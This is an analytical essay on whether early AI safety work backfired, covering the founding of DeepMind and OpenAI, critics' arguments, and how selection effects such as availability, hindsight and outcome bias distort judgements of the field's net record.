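# Did early AI safety efforts backfire? Selection effects and the net record

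## What is the claim that AI safety efforts backfired?

AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, which many of the people doing it think could include human extinction. A large part of it is alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A small group began working on AI safety around 2000, two decades before ChatGPT and long before anyone agreed on what would help. The backfire narrative is the claim that these early efforts, taken together, made the danger worse, mainly by helping to start the companies that now race to build the most capable systems. Opponents of this claim think the critics remember a few spectacular failures and leave out most of what the field did.

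### From two institutes to a funded field

The first AI safety organisation was founded to bring advanced AI about sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He then came to fear that a machine much more intelligent than people could endanger them, and by 2005 the institute was working on that risk instead. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 and studied AI among other large questions about humanity's prospects.

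These people mostly wrote and held conferences. Yudkowsky's essays gathered an online community, the rationalists, around the forum LessWrong. From 2006 his institute ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly meeting where people interested in advanced AI met people with money. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their incomes and careers, overlapped with the rationalists and gradually adopted the cause. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument to a general audience. The same year, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and four others set up the Future of Life Institute to spread concern about AI and fund research.

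Early spending on AI safety was tiny. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), MIRI and the Oxford institute did almost all the work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. Spending reached about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme. (The figures for companies are rough guesses that assume $300,000 per researcher.) *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time in the field in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The money has grown faster than the headcount. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects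 to pass $1 billion in 2026. Although commitments are not the same as spending, $1 billion from this one donor would be more than 500 times the whole field's budget in 2014.

### What the critics point to

Critics nearly always cite the same examples. People who worried about AI helped to found, fund or inspire DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and all three are now frontier companies, meaning they train the most capable models. Safety-minded researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as an alignment technique. It trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and it became the step that turns a raw language model into an assistant that companies can sell. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, partly at the urging of safety-minded directors. Within a week he was back, and most of those who had voted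 against him had lost their seats. Critics also cite failed safety bills and protests that they think mainly put people off.

All of this happened. Whether any of it was a backfire is a separate matter, and an everyday case shows why.

Suppose some residents put up a sign at a flooded quarry warning of deep water and danger of death. Five teenagers jumped in the summer before, and twelve jump in this summer. But this summer was hot, and a video of the quarry had gone round the local schools, so suppose ten would have jumped without the sign. That ten is the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the action. An action's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, so the sign added two jumpers, not the seven you get by comparing the two summers. This is a *backfire*, because the sign left the risk higher than it would otherwise have been. If twelve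 would have jumped anyway, the sign failed but didn't backfire, and if fifteen would have, it worked, even though the number of jumpers more than doubled.

*Attribution* is the share of an outcome that we credit to or blame on one contributor among several. The heat, the video and the sign all contributed, and whoever shot the video may deserve more of the blame than the residents do. The residents also hung a lifebuoy by the water and paid for swimming lessons. Their *net record* is the total benefits of their actions minus the total harms, each measured against its own counterfactual.

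We can compare quarries with and without signs, but there is only one history of AI, so every claim about what the early advocates caused rests on a guess about what would have happened without them.

### Landau-Taylor's argument

Versions of this narrative had circulated for years. The philosopher and historian Émile Torres gave a long one in a 2024 Salon article, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, quoting Altman's half-joking remark that Yudkowsky had first interested many of the people building AI in the subject. Torres thought it plausible that there would be no AI race without the "doomers".

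The strongest statement comes from Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for the magazine Palladium, because it joins the history to a mechanism and then to a prediction. Laid out in steps, some of which the essay leaves implicit, the argument runs like this:

1. Someone who comes to believe that superintelligent AI is achievable and supremely powerful has a strong reason to build it, or to back whoever does. The attached warning does little to remove that reason.
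2. Safety advocates spent two decades spreading this belief, first of all among technology founders and investors.
3. Some of those listeners founded and funded the leading AI companies, and the movement then supplied the companies with talented researchers.
4. So the advocates sped up the development they feared.
5. They are now taking the same message to governments, above all that of the United States.
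6. For a hundred years the US government has responded to powerful new technologies by driving their development for military purposes.
7. So the advocates will speed up AI a second time.

Landau-Taylor compares the first round of AI safety efforts to environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power, which led to coal plants being built instead. He also thinks the outcome was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the then head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might inspire people to accelerate AI research. By his account, both agreed that this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh it. This account relies on his memory of private conversations, and it is more relevant to whether the advocates should have known better than to how much damage they did.

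Steps 2 and 3 are largely documented. Step 4 requires evidence about what would have happened without the safety efforts, but the essay instead describes connections between people. A founder who heard about AI at a safety conference might otherwise have heard about it somewhere else a year later, or never.

Step 6 seems weaker than Landau-Taylor allows, because his own comparison to nuclear power counts against it. If anti-nuclear campaigners did get coal plants built, then public fear held back a powerful technology in a country whose government supposedly always pushes such technologies forward. The military precedent is real, since the US government did spend heavily on bombs and rockets, but nuclear power is a precedent for the opposite outcome.

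Landau-Taylor himself sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and rates the premises of the doom argument as anything from likely but unproven to very unlikely. He therefore judges the advocates by their own standards, arguing that if they are right about the danger, they have made it worse. Someone who shares his doubts could conclude that they merely helped to create a useful industry. He also argues that slowing AI down would not help, since American institutions are getting less competent. But many people who want to slow AI down want more time for alignment research, which can accumulate whether or not governments improve.

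### A longer list of ways to do harm

Speeding up AI is only one way for safety work to go wrong. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, collected eight that he takes seriously:

- Policy work can produce bad regulation, raise the risk of conflict between great powers, or shift power in a harmful direction. Too much centralisation invites authoritarian rule, and too little makes misuse easier.
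- Activists can polarise people against the cause.
- Techniques that keep AI under human control may make a takeover by a human group more likely, and that could be worse than a takeover by AI.
- Attempts to control AI systems may set up a hostile relationship with them.
- If AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, controlling them could itself be a serious wrong.
- Weak or misleading safety work can give companies cover and everyone else a false sense of security.
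- As the field grows and professionalises, it may lose some of its honesty and care in reasoning.
- Research, recruitment, funding and publicity can all make AI more capable sooner.

None of these mechanisms comes with an estimate of its size. Several concern what might happen once AI is far more powerful, so there can't yet be evidence of them in anyone's record. Evidence from the early years could exist for the last one, and for polarisation and false security. Schmied puts the chance that the field has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", and stresses that this number could easily change.

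He opens his list with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded. Karnofsky made the remark in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether someone choosing a well-defined AI safety project could be 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky answered that he tended to think they were worse than 51 to 49, meaning even closer to a coin toss.

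Karnofsky's near-50/50 estimate was about one person's project, not the whole field, and it covered the project's effects on the entire long-run future. He said that handing out malaria nets would also come out near 50/50 on that measure. For effects over a few decades, he found 60 to 40 more reasonable. When Wiblin asked about doubling all the safety work at once, Karnofsky agreed that the odds would probably beat 51 to 49, because noise shrinks as the sample grows.

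Suppose each project independently does one unit of good with probability 0.51 or one unit of harm with probability 0.49. The sum of a thousand such projects is positive about 73% of the time, and the sum of ten thousand about 98% of the time. But real safety projects are neither independent nor equal in size. They share ideas, funders and blind spots, so they can all be wrong together, and founding one company may have a larger effect than a thousand papers.

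### The case on the other side

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to an effective altruism conference and came away worried that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting people who could be helping the world's poor. He wrote an article to that effect. Eleven years later, in Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he took it back. He had met Chris Olah there, who went on to more or less found the study of what happens inside neural networks and to co-found Anthropic. He had also met Amanda Askell, now responsible for the character of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. They had staked their careers on AI mattering enormously, and they were right. Matthews now trusts the forecasts of this community much more than he did. (He also now works for Coefficient Giving, which funds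 a good deal of it.)

One commenter on the post agreed that the community had been right about where AI was heading, but doubted that it had changed much about the danger. He said films had spread the idea of hostile machines for decades, and companies would have paid for research into how their models work internally anyway, because customers don't want a black box. Another commenter thought it was a stronger criticism that early safety thinking may have made the AI race start earlier and run faster.

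The blogger henryaj makes that second point in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. He writes that virologists were right that viruses are dangerous, and that laboratory work to make them more dangerous may have caused a pandemic (this is disputed). Similarly, he argues, a few effective altruists worked out early that language models improve predictably with scale, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. He concedes that all of it might have happened anyway.

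The defenders' best reply is based on work already done, not on forecasts. One commenter listed what the community had helped to build: better-staffed government institutes for testing AI, independent evaluators, training programmes, and a body of policy work, much of it by people who took lower pay to do it. He conceded that some of this would have happened without them, but said that getting it sooner still counts for something. Critics who rely on dramatic stories will miss this kind of work. Another commenter objected that a fully staffed institute is only a step towards lower risk. The defender agreed, but answered that AI had not yet been able to cause a disaster, so nobody could yet have prevented one.

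### Three different questions

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three questions: whether some early actions backfired, whether most of them did, and whether the combined effect of all of them is negative.

The share of actions that backfired doesn't determine whether their total effect was good or bad. If nine actions do one unit of good each and a tenth does twenty units of harm, only one backfired, but the sum is minus eleven. If instead six do one unit of harm each and four do five units of good each, most backfired, but the sum is plus fourteen. *Counterproductive altruism* makes the general point that a class of interventions can be net negative even if almost every example of it is positive, so anyone judging the class has to look at its worst members as well as its best.

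A single well-documented case is enough to settle the first question. Answering the second requires a reasonably complete list of what the field did, including the dull projects. The third requires the size of each effect, and the largest effects matter far more than the number of cases on either side. Landau-Taylor and Torres draw conclusions about the total effect from evidence that mostly suits the first question. Matthews's retraction is about who predicted what, so it doesn't directly answer any of the three. Karnofsky's odds are for a single project and Schmied's 60% is for the whole field, so the two numbers don't conflict.

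## How can true stories of failure give a false overall picture?

Even if every case on the critics' list is true, the list could still mislead people about how often early AI safety work backfired. People judge the field by the cases they have heard of and remember, which are not a fair sample of everything it did. Statisticians call this kind of distortion a *selection effect*.

### The arithmetic of uneven memory

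Suppose a field took 100 actions, of which 20 backfired and 80 did some good. Backfires make good stories, so people remember each one with probability 0.8, but they remember each success with probability only 0.2. They will then remember about 16 backfires and 16 successes. Every story they remember is true, but the field will seem to them to have backfired half the time instead of one time in five.

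More generally, let b be the share of actions that backfired, r_b the probability that people remember a backfire, and r_s the probability that they remember a success. The share of backfires among the cases they remember is then

b·r_b / (b·r_b + (1 − b)·r_s)

The part before the slash stands for the backfires they remember, and the part after it for everything they remember.

In the example, the true odds of a backfire are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Multiplying these by r_b / r_s, which is 4 here, gives remembered odds of 1 to 1. The distortion depends only on this ratio, so people who remember 8% of backfires and 2% of successes end up with the same picture as people who remember 80% of backfires and 20% of successes.

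The formula also works in the other direction. If people were four times as likely to remember a success as a backfire, a field that backfired half the time would seem to backfire only 20% of the time. So we can't use the formula to settle who is right about AI safety without some idea of how much more likely people are to remember a backfire than a success. If half the cases someone can think of are backfires, the field's record might really be that bad, or it might be good and the backfires easier to remember.

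### Famous names

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In a classic test of this idea, they played people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous people of the other, such as William Fulbright. Some listeners wrote down all the names they could remember, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

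This gives us real values for the formula. Listeners remembered a famous name with probability 0.65 and a less famous one with probability 0.42, so famous names made up 49% of the list but 59% of what people recalled. If people were likewise about 1.5 times as likely to remember a backfire as a success, a field that backfired 20% of the time would seem to backfire 28% of the time. That is still a distortion, but a much smaller one than in the invented example.

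However, most people hear about AI safety at third or fourth hand. A journalist decides which events to report, a reader remembers some of them, and the reader then retells a few to friends. If each of these three steps independently favoured backfires by the ratio in the experiment, the combined ratio would be about 3.7, and a 20% share of backfires would look like 48%. Nobody has measured the bias at each step for AI safety, but moderate biases can combine to produce a large overall distortion.

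The famous-names result is more than fifty years old. FORRT's *Availability*, a page in an online catalogue of replications, lists no repeat of it but does list a successful repeat of another experiment from the same paper. In that experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V occur more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, probably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In 2016 Ebersole and colleagues tested about 2,900 people and found the same mistake, with a medium-sized effect of half a standard deviation.

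Some psychologists have made a related claim, that people judge by how easy recall feels, separately from which examples they recall. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reports that journals' tendency to publish only positive results could account for all 200 significant findings in favour of this claim, and that the only registered replication did not support it. The memory formula doesn't depend on this claim, because it requires only that people recall some kinds of case more readily than others and then treat what they recall as a fair sample.

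### Bad deeds, our own and other people's

People remember some cases because they are famous, and might remember others because they went badly. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (2001), Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues reviewed research on everything from marriages to smells and concluded that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones of the same kind. In one hiring study they describe, it took 3.8 unfavourable pieces of information to turn interviewers against a candidate they had been inclined to accept, but 8.8 favourable ones to change their minds about a candidate they had been inclined to reject.

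That finding concerns how heavily people weigh what they know. Baumeister and colleagues are much more cautious about memory. They call the evidence that people remember bad things better "limited", and they don't think this tendency dominates, because people also like to remember pleasant things about themselves. *In Human Memory, Good Can Be Stronger Than Bad*, by Sedikides and Skowronski, goes further and argues that memory often favours the good. Baumeister and colleagues' review may also have a selection effect of its own, because it started from about 100 replies to an email request rather than a systematic search.

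Much of this conflict goes away once we separate people's memories of their own deeds from their memories of other people's. In *Does a Person Selectively Recall the Good or the Bad*, Ritchie, Sedikides and Skowronski had students list good and bad deeds of their own and of an acquaintance. Two months later, the students recalled 65% of their own good deeds and 35% of their bad ones, but 37% of the acquaintance's good deeds and 63% of the bad.

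With those numbers, the formula makes a record with 20% backfires look like 12% to the person whose record it is and 30% to the acquaintance. If people remember movements as they remember individuals, insiders will underestimate the share of backfires and outsiders will overestimate it, and their estimates will differ by a factor of more than two.

This is only an analogy, and a shaky one. The experiment had 29 participants. In a similar one with 25, the difference for acquaintances was so small that it could have been chance, and in a third it didn't appear for acquaintances in general. People in the third study remembered more good deeds of someone they liked and more bad deeds of someone they disliked, which seems closer to the case of a movement with friends and enemies. In all three, people tended to remember their own good deeds, so there is somewhat better evidence that insiders will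 be too generous than that outsiders will be too harsh.

Bad examples can also carry more weight in judgements of character than in judgements of ability. Baumeister and colleagues reviewed several studies which found that one dishonest act affects people's opinion of someone's morals more than one honest act does. Some of the studies they reviewed found the reverse for intelligence, since anyone can do something stupid but only a clever person can do something brilliant. Landau-Taylor's complaint that safety advocates foresaw the harm and went ahead is largely about character, while Matthews's praise for their forecasts is about ability, so each uses the sort of example that carries the most weight in the kind of judgement he is making.

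### Knowing how it turned out

Everyone who assesses the early advocates today knows what happened next, and knowing an outcome makes it seem to have been more likely. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know how it ended put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Another group, falsely told that the Gurkhas had won, also rated a Gurkha victory as more likely than the uninformed students had.

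Fischhoff tried this with 24 reported outcomes, and every one of them seemed more likely to people who believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. Believing in an outcome also changed which facts the students thought were important. Those who believed the British had won gave much more weight to a line about British officers learning caution from their defeats than those who believed the Gurkhas had won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it, but they couldn't fully do so.

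The replication record here is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025, and one successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, which had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations.

If the effect is real, it biases both sides of the argument about AI. A critic who knows that OpenAI became one of the most powerful companies in the world will find it obvious that worried people shouldn't have helped to start it, and will pick out the conference conversations that led to it. Hindsight also makes the AI race seem inevitable. If the race was bound to happen, the advocates can't have caused much of it, which is the defenders' favourite reply. A defender who is sure that someone else would have built the same companies a year later may be making the same mistake as Fischhoff's students.

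Outcome bias, a separate error, is judging a decision by its result even when the person deciding could not have known the result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 by asking students to rate medical decisions, such as a doctor's choice to perform a risky heart operation. The students rated the decision higher when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. People who know that Altman returned to OpenAI within a week may similarly underrate the board's reasons for dismissing him.

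But it is correct to look at results when asking whether an action backfired, because that is a question about results. Outcome bias is a problem only if we then infer that a decision was foolish because its results were bad, or wise because they were good.

### Disasters that didn't happen

When safety work succeeds completely, the harm it was meant to prevent never happens. A flood barrier that holds makes no headlines, and nobody can identify the people who would have drowned without it. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about fifteen dollars in later damage.

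Prevention can push r_s close to zero. If half of the 80 successes in the earlier example of 100 actions consisted of preventing something, and nobody remembered any of these, people would still remember 16 backfires but only 8 successes. The field would then seem to have backfired two-thirds of the time.

Researchers can estimate how much damage flood defences prevent, because floods recur and some places prepare for them better than others. They can't do the same for AI safety, because there is only one history of AI to study, and this weakens the comparison. The voters' behaviour is still a good reason to expect people to overlook prevention. But it doesn't justify crediting the field with a particular number of unseen successes, because a movement that had prevented nothing could make the same claim.

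### Interviews that asked about mistakes

The questions people ask about a record can also affect which parts of it they hear about. The best-documented example in AI safety is *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024 for the research organisation FAR AI. McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and which work would do most to prevent one. His last question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes, and his list included no question about what it had done well.

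The experts came up with plenty of mistakes:

- Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract theory.
- Eight thought it was too insular.
- Six criticised its communication with the public.
- Five thought that the existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was probably bad.
- Four complained that people deferred too much to a few leading figures.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI and was one of the 17, said of the community's record that "it quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

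The interviews are good evidence about which mistakes experts have in mind, but almost no evidence about how those mistakes compare with the successes. Critics could reasonably cite them as damaging testimony, since insiders might be expected to flatter themselves. But any organisation, even a hospital that saves thousands of lives, would produce a list of mistakes if you asked 17 knowledgeable people for one.

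Most of the complaints aren't about backfires. Too much theory or too little contact with other fields would mean that the work achieved less than it could have, not that it made AI more dangerous. The clearest exceptions are the complaint about the companies and the worry that extreme messages put people off. Some of the complaints also contradict each other. Several experts thought prominent advocates sounded too extreme, while David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought people were too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. Three experts thought campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, while one supported a pause. Contradictory complaints can't all be right, so the length of the list exaggerates the number of things that went wrong.

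McLean is open about most of this. He warns that if five people raised a point, the other twelve didn't necessarily disagree, since they may never have discussed it. He chose people partly for their variety of opinion and partly because he could reach them. All of them took the risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and none came from MIRI, though several criticised it. He also acknowledges that his questions leaned negative, and says he came away fairly optimistic about the field.

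### What the field leaves out of its own accounts

Unlike McLean's question, which selected for failure, the reports that organisations write about themselves select for success. A group that depends on donations has an incentive to publicise its cited papers and the graduates who got good jobs, and training programmes in particular choose which outcomes to report. Groups that closed down usually don't write reports.

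Researchers have checked how large this kind of distortion gets in psychology, where journals mostly publish experiments that worked. Replication Index cites a 2026 study by Tyner and colleagues in which only about half of the social-science claims that were originally statistically significant held up when retested. A reader who trusted the journals would have believed all of them. Nobody has similarly checked the achievements that AI safety organisations list in their annual reports.

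Some harms go unrecorded. A student might read an essay about the dangers of superintelligence, find the power more interesting than the danger, and spend a career making AI models more capable. The essay's author will never hear about it, and neither will the critics, because they concentrate on founders and funders famous enough for journalists to have traced their influences. If there are hundreds of such students, even the harshest critics may be underestimating this harm. But a student who meant to work on capabilities and changed direction after reading the essay would also go unrecorded, so untraceable influence doesn't obviously favour one side.

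Which distortion is larger probably depends on where someone gets their information. Someone who reads magazine essays about the AI race will mostly hear about failures, while a donor who reads grant applications will mostly hear about successes. Averaging the two impressions wouldn't give an accurate picture, since there's no reason to expect the errors to be the same size.

### Pessimization

There is an argument that backfires come to mind so easily because they really are common, at least in movements that try to change the world. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, uses the word "pessimization" for achieving the opposite of one's goal. He distinguishes three forms of it:

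- In direct pessimization, an enemy deliberately does whatever harms you most.
- In indirect pessimization, your own ideas or tools help other people to bring about what you were trying to prevent.
- In perverse pessimization, a group sabotages its own cause, for example because its members would lose their status if the problem went away.

AI safety is one of his examples of the indirect form. His account resembles Landau-Taylor's, but he puts more weight on the advocates' lack of useful suggestions about what to do. He thinks this is why much of the energy they aroused went into founding AI companies. He makes a similar point about asteroid defence. Dangerous asteroids almost never hit the Earth, so if engineers learned to steer them, the most likely cause of an impact might be someone steering one towards us.

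The argument includes a mechanism as well as stories. People have to understand a danger to work on it, and what they learn is useful to others with different aims. This is a good reason to expect some backfires, but we can't use it to estimate how many. We can't estimate that from Ngo's examples either, because people already associate communism and environmentalism with things going wrong. A fair test would start with a list of movements chosen without regard to how they ended.

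A 2025 reply, *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, offers more ordinary explanations for the same cases. Sometimes activists work on a problem, fail to affect it, and then look responsible because they were involved. Sometimes they make one big mistake, which in some areas is enough to outweigh everything else they did. And sometimes opportunists use a popular cause for their own purposes, as the critic thinks some businessmen did with AI safety.

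The critic mainly objects that Ngo compares real movements with imaginary ones that never make mistakes. Real activists must choose allies without knowing which ones they will need. Environmentalists who want to stop an oil refinery may need the support of people who just don't like building work near their homes, and those people may later oppose a solar farm. The critic argues that it is fairer to compare a movement with whichever one would have taken its place. By this standard, AI safety comes out well above average, because without it the people thinking about advanced AI would have been optimistic futurists who hardly noticed the risks.

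The objection to the faultless baseline is correct, as an example shows. Suppose the danger from AI now stands at 30 on some scale, and would have been 10 with a faultless safety movement and 35 with no movement at all. The real movement did 20 points worse than the faultless one but still reduced the danger by 5, so it would be a mistake to say it backfired.

But the critic's baseline is a guess. We don't know that optimistic futurists would have filled the gap, or that they would have been good at raising money for AI companies. If they had remained a small and eccentric group, the race might have started later. A movement could also be better than its likely replacement and still be no better than having no movement at all.

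The critic also worries that the word "pessimization" could be used against anyone who tries something difficult and fails, while people who never tried will escape blame, even if their inaction did more harm.

Ngo replied in the comments, agreeing that the concept is dangerous and could demoralise people. He had himself made the same objection to "Moloch", the writer Scott Alexander's name for failures of coordination, because it compares the real world with one where everybody cooperates perfectly. He now thinks people shouldn't use either idea directly to decide what to do, since trying not to fail is a poor guide to action. He hopes that different cases of pessimization share a remedy, and looks for it in virtues such as courage and integrity. He also wants to describe the mechanisms more precisely, and said that if he can't, this should count against the concept. The critic found this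 helpful, and came to see pessimization as a prediction that a single kind of remedy will work for most of these failures.

That prediction is about how to avoid future backfires, and the two of them never tried to count how many of the field's past actions backfired. Another commenter's suggestion matters more for the overall record. He accepted that some errors push a movement directly away from its goal, but thought they are rarely stronger than the forces pushing it towards the goal. He therefore thought that movements that did backfire were mostly unlucky and made one or two big mistakes.

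### When one mistake outweighs eighty successes

If he is right, correcting for uneven memory won't help much, because the formula corrects the number of backfires but not their size.

In the earlier example of 100 actions, if each of the 80 successes did one unit of good and each of the 20 backfires did one unit of harm, the total would be plus 60. If one of those backfires instead did 100 units of harm, the total would be 80 minus 19 minus 100, or minus 39, although the share of backfires would still be 20%. The total becomes negative once that one backfire does more than 61 units of harm.

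In this second case, the people with the least accurate memories may come closest to the truth. Someone who remembers 16 backfires, including the enormous one, and only 16 successes will put the total at minus 99, which is much too low but correctly negative. Someone who corrects the share of backfires from 50% to 20%, but assumes they are all about as large as the successes, will wrongly conclude that the field did well.

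Fair sampling doesn't solve this either. An auditor who picked 10 of the 100 actions at random and studied them thoroughly would have a 90% chance of missing the one that matters. The auditor would most likely find about eight successes and two small backfires, and would write a favourable report.

A single very large success would have the opposite effect. If one of the 80 successes did 100 units of good and all the backfires were small, the total would be plus 159. But a success of that size would probably prevent a catastrophe, so people might never learn that it had happened, whereas the largest candidates for harm are well-known companies. People are therefore likely to overlook the largest successes more often than the largest harms, though this doesn't show that any success of that size has occurred.

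The most useful evidence would be about the few actions whose effects might have been enormous, above all the help that safety advocates gave to the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If that help brought dangerous AI forward by several years, no plausible number of good training courses is likely to make up for it. If it did so only by a few weeks, the smaller projects matter a great deal and are worth counting properly.

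## How much did AI safety advocates speed up the race to build advanced AI?

Safety advocates introduced DeepMind's founder to his first major investor, gave OpenAI $30 million, and led the first investment round in Anthropic. Nobody seriously disputes these facts, but people disagree about what would have happened without the help, and the answer could be different for each company.

Safety advocates' help may have led to a company that nobody would otherwise have founded, or brought one forward by a year or two. Either would have sped up AI. But the help may only have changed who ran a company that someone was going to build anyway. In that case, AI may not have arrived any sooner, and the effect of the help depends on whether the safety-minded founders behaved better than the people they displaced would have.

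### DeepMind

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit that August. Peter Thiel, an investor and one of the main donors to Yudkowsky's institute, gave a party at his house in San Francisco. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, whose firm then invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million).

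Jaan Tallinn says his fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Elon Musk invested after Demis Hassabis told him that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars and destroy them there.

The introduction probably wasn't essential. Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess, so he would probably have found another way to reach him. It is less clear who else would have paid for AGI research in 2010. According to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 account of DeepMind, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was contrarian. He had stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him.

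AI researchers could raise much more money after those two years than before. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students showed that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs far better than researchers had expected. Baidu offered the three $12 million. According to Metz and colleagues, Hinton then held an auction in which Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid, and he stopped it at $44 million because he wanted to work for Google. By the end of that year Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind.

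DeepMind didn't cause this excitement, so the money would have arrived without DeepMind. If the founders had failed to raise anything in 2010, they could probably have raised money two years later. That suggests Thiel and Yudkowsky sped up DeepMind's founding by two years at most, unless the founders would have given up in the meantime. In that case, they might well have gone to work for Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014 anyway.

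Safety advocates probably affected AI as a whole less than they affected DeepMind. Google had its own research group, Google Brain, which worked on the same techniques. DeepMind's most famous early result came in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players about ten years before most researchers expected it. Their forecast could have been wrong, so the early win doesn't show that DeepMind sped up AI by ten years. Facebook also had a team working on Go at the time. DeepMind may have sped up the race more by alarming Musk than through its own research.

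### The founding of OpenAI

Musk had invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology, and he lost his stake when Google bought the company. In July 2015, at his birthday party, he argued about AI with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Metz and colleagues report that Page looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing for resources, with the best one winning. Musk thought this would end humanity.

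In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he would rather someone other than Google did it first. He proposed a nonprofit "Manhattan Project for AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence made public largely through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

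Musk's motive is on record too. Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, describes a November 2015 email in which he explained why he would give the project time he owed to SpaceX and Tesla: if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief". (He eventually lost the lawsuit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late.)

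The founders' fear of AI is well documented, though how much of it came from the safety movement is partly inference. Altman recommended Bostrom's book, and DT Next quotes him as saying that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". But the quote comes from the same half-joking post as his remark about Yudkowsky's influence on AI builders, in which he was teasing a critic of his company.

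The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico has a weaker connection to OpenAI's founding. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who later became OpenAI's chief scientist, both attended, and soon afterwards Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research. But Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, and Altman's first emails to him don't mention the conference. It may have helped Musk meet researchers, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI's founding depended on it.

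Altman's recollection suggests that no one else would have started a company like OpenAI, at least not soon. "People were afraid to talk to me," he told Bloomberg (quoted in Fortune, 2025), because the idea of building AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014. The researchers he wanted to hire, however, were in great demand. According to the emails, by early 2016 Facebook was paying one candidate $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. DeepMind was preparing counteroffers to everyone on the founding team. These researchers would have worked on neural networks wherever they went, but OpenAI gave them a different goal and was later unusually willing to bet everything on larger models.

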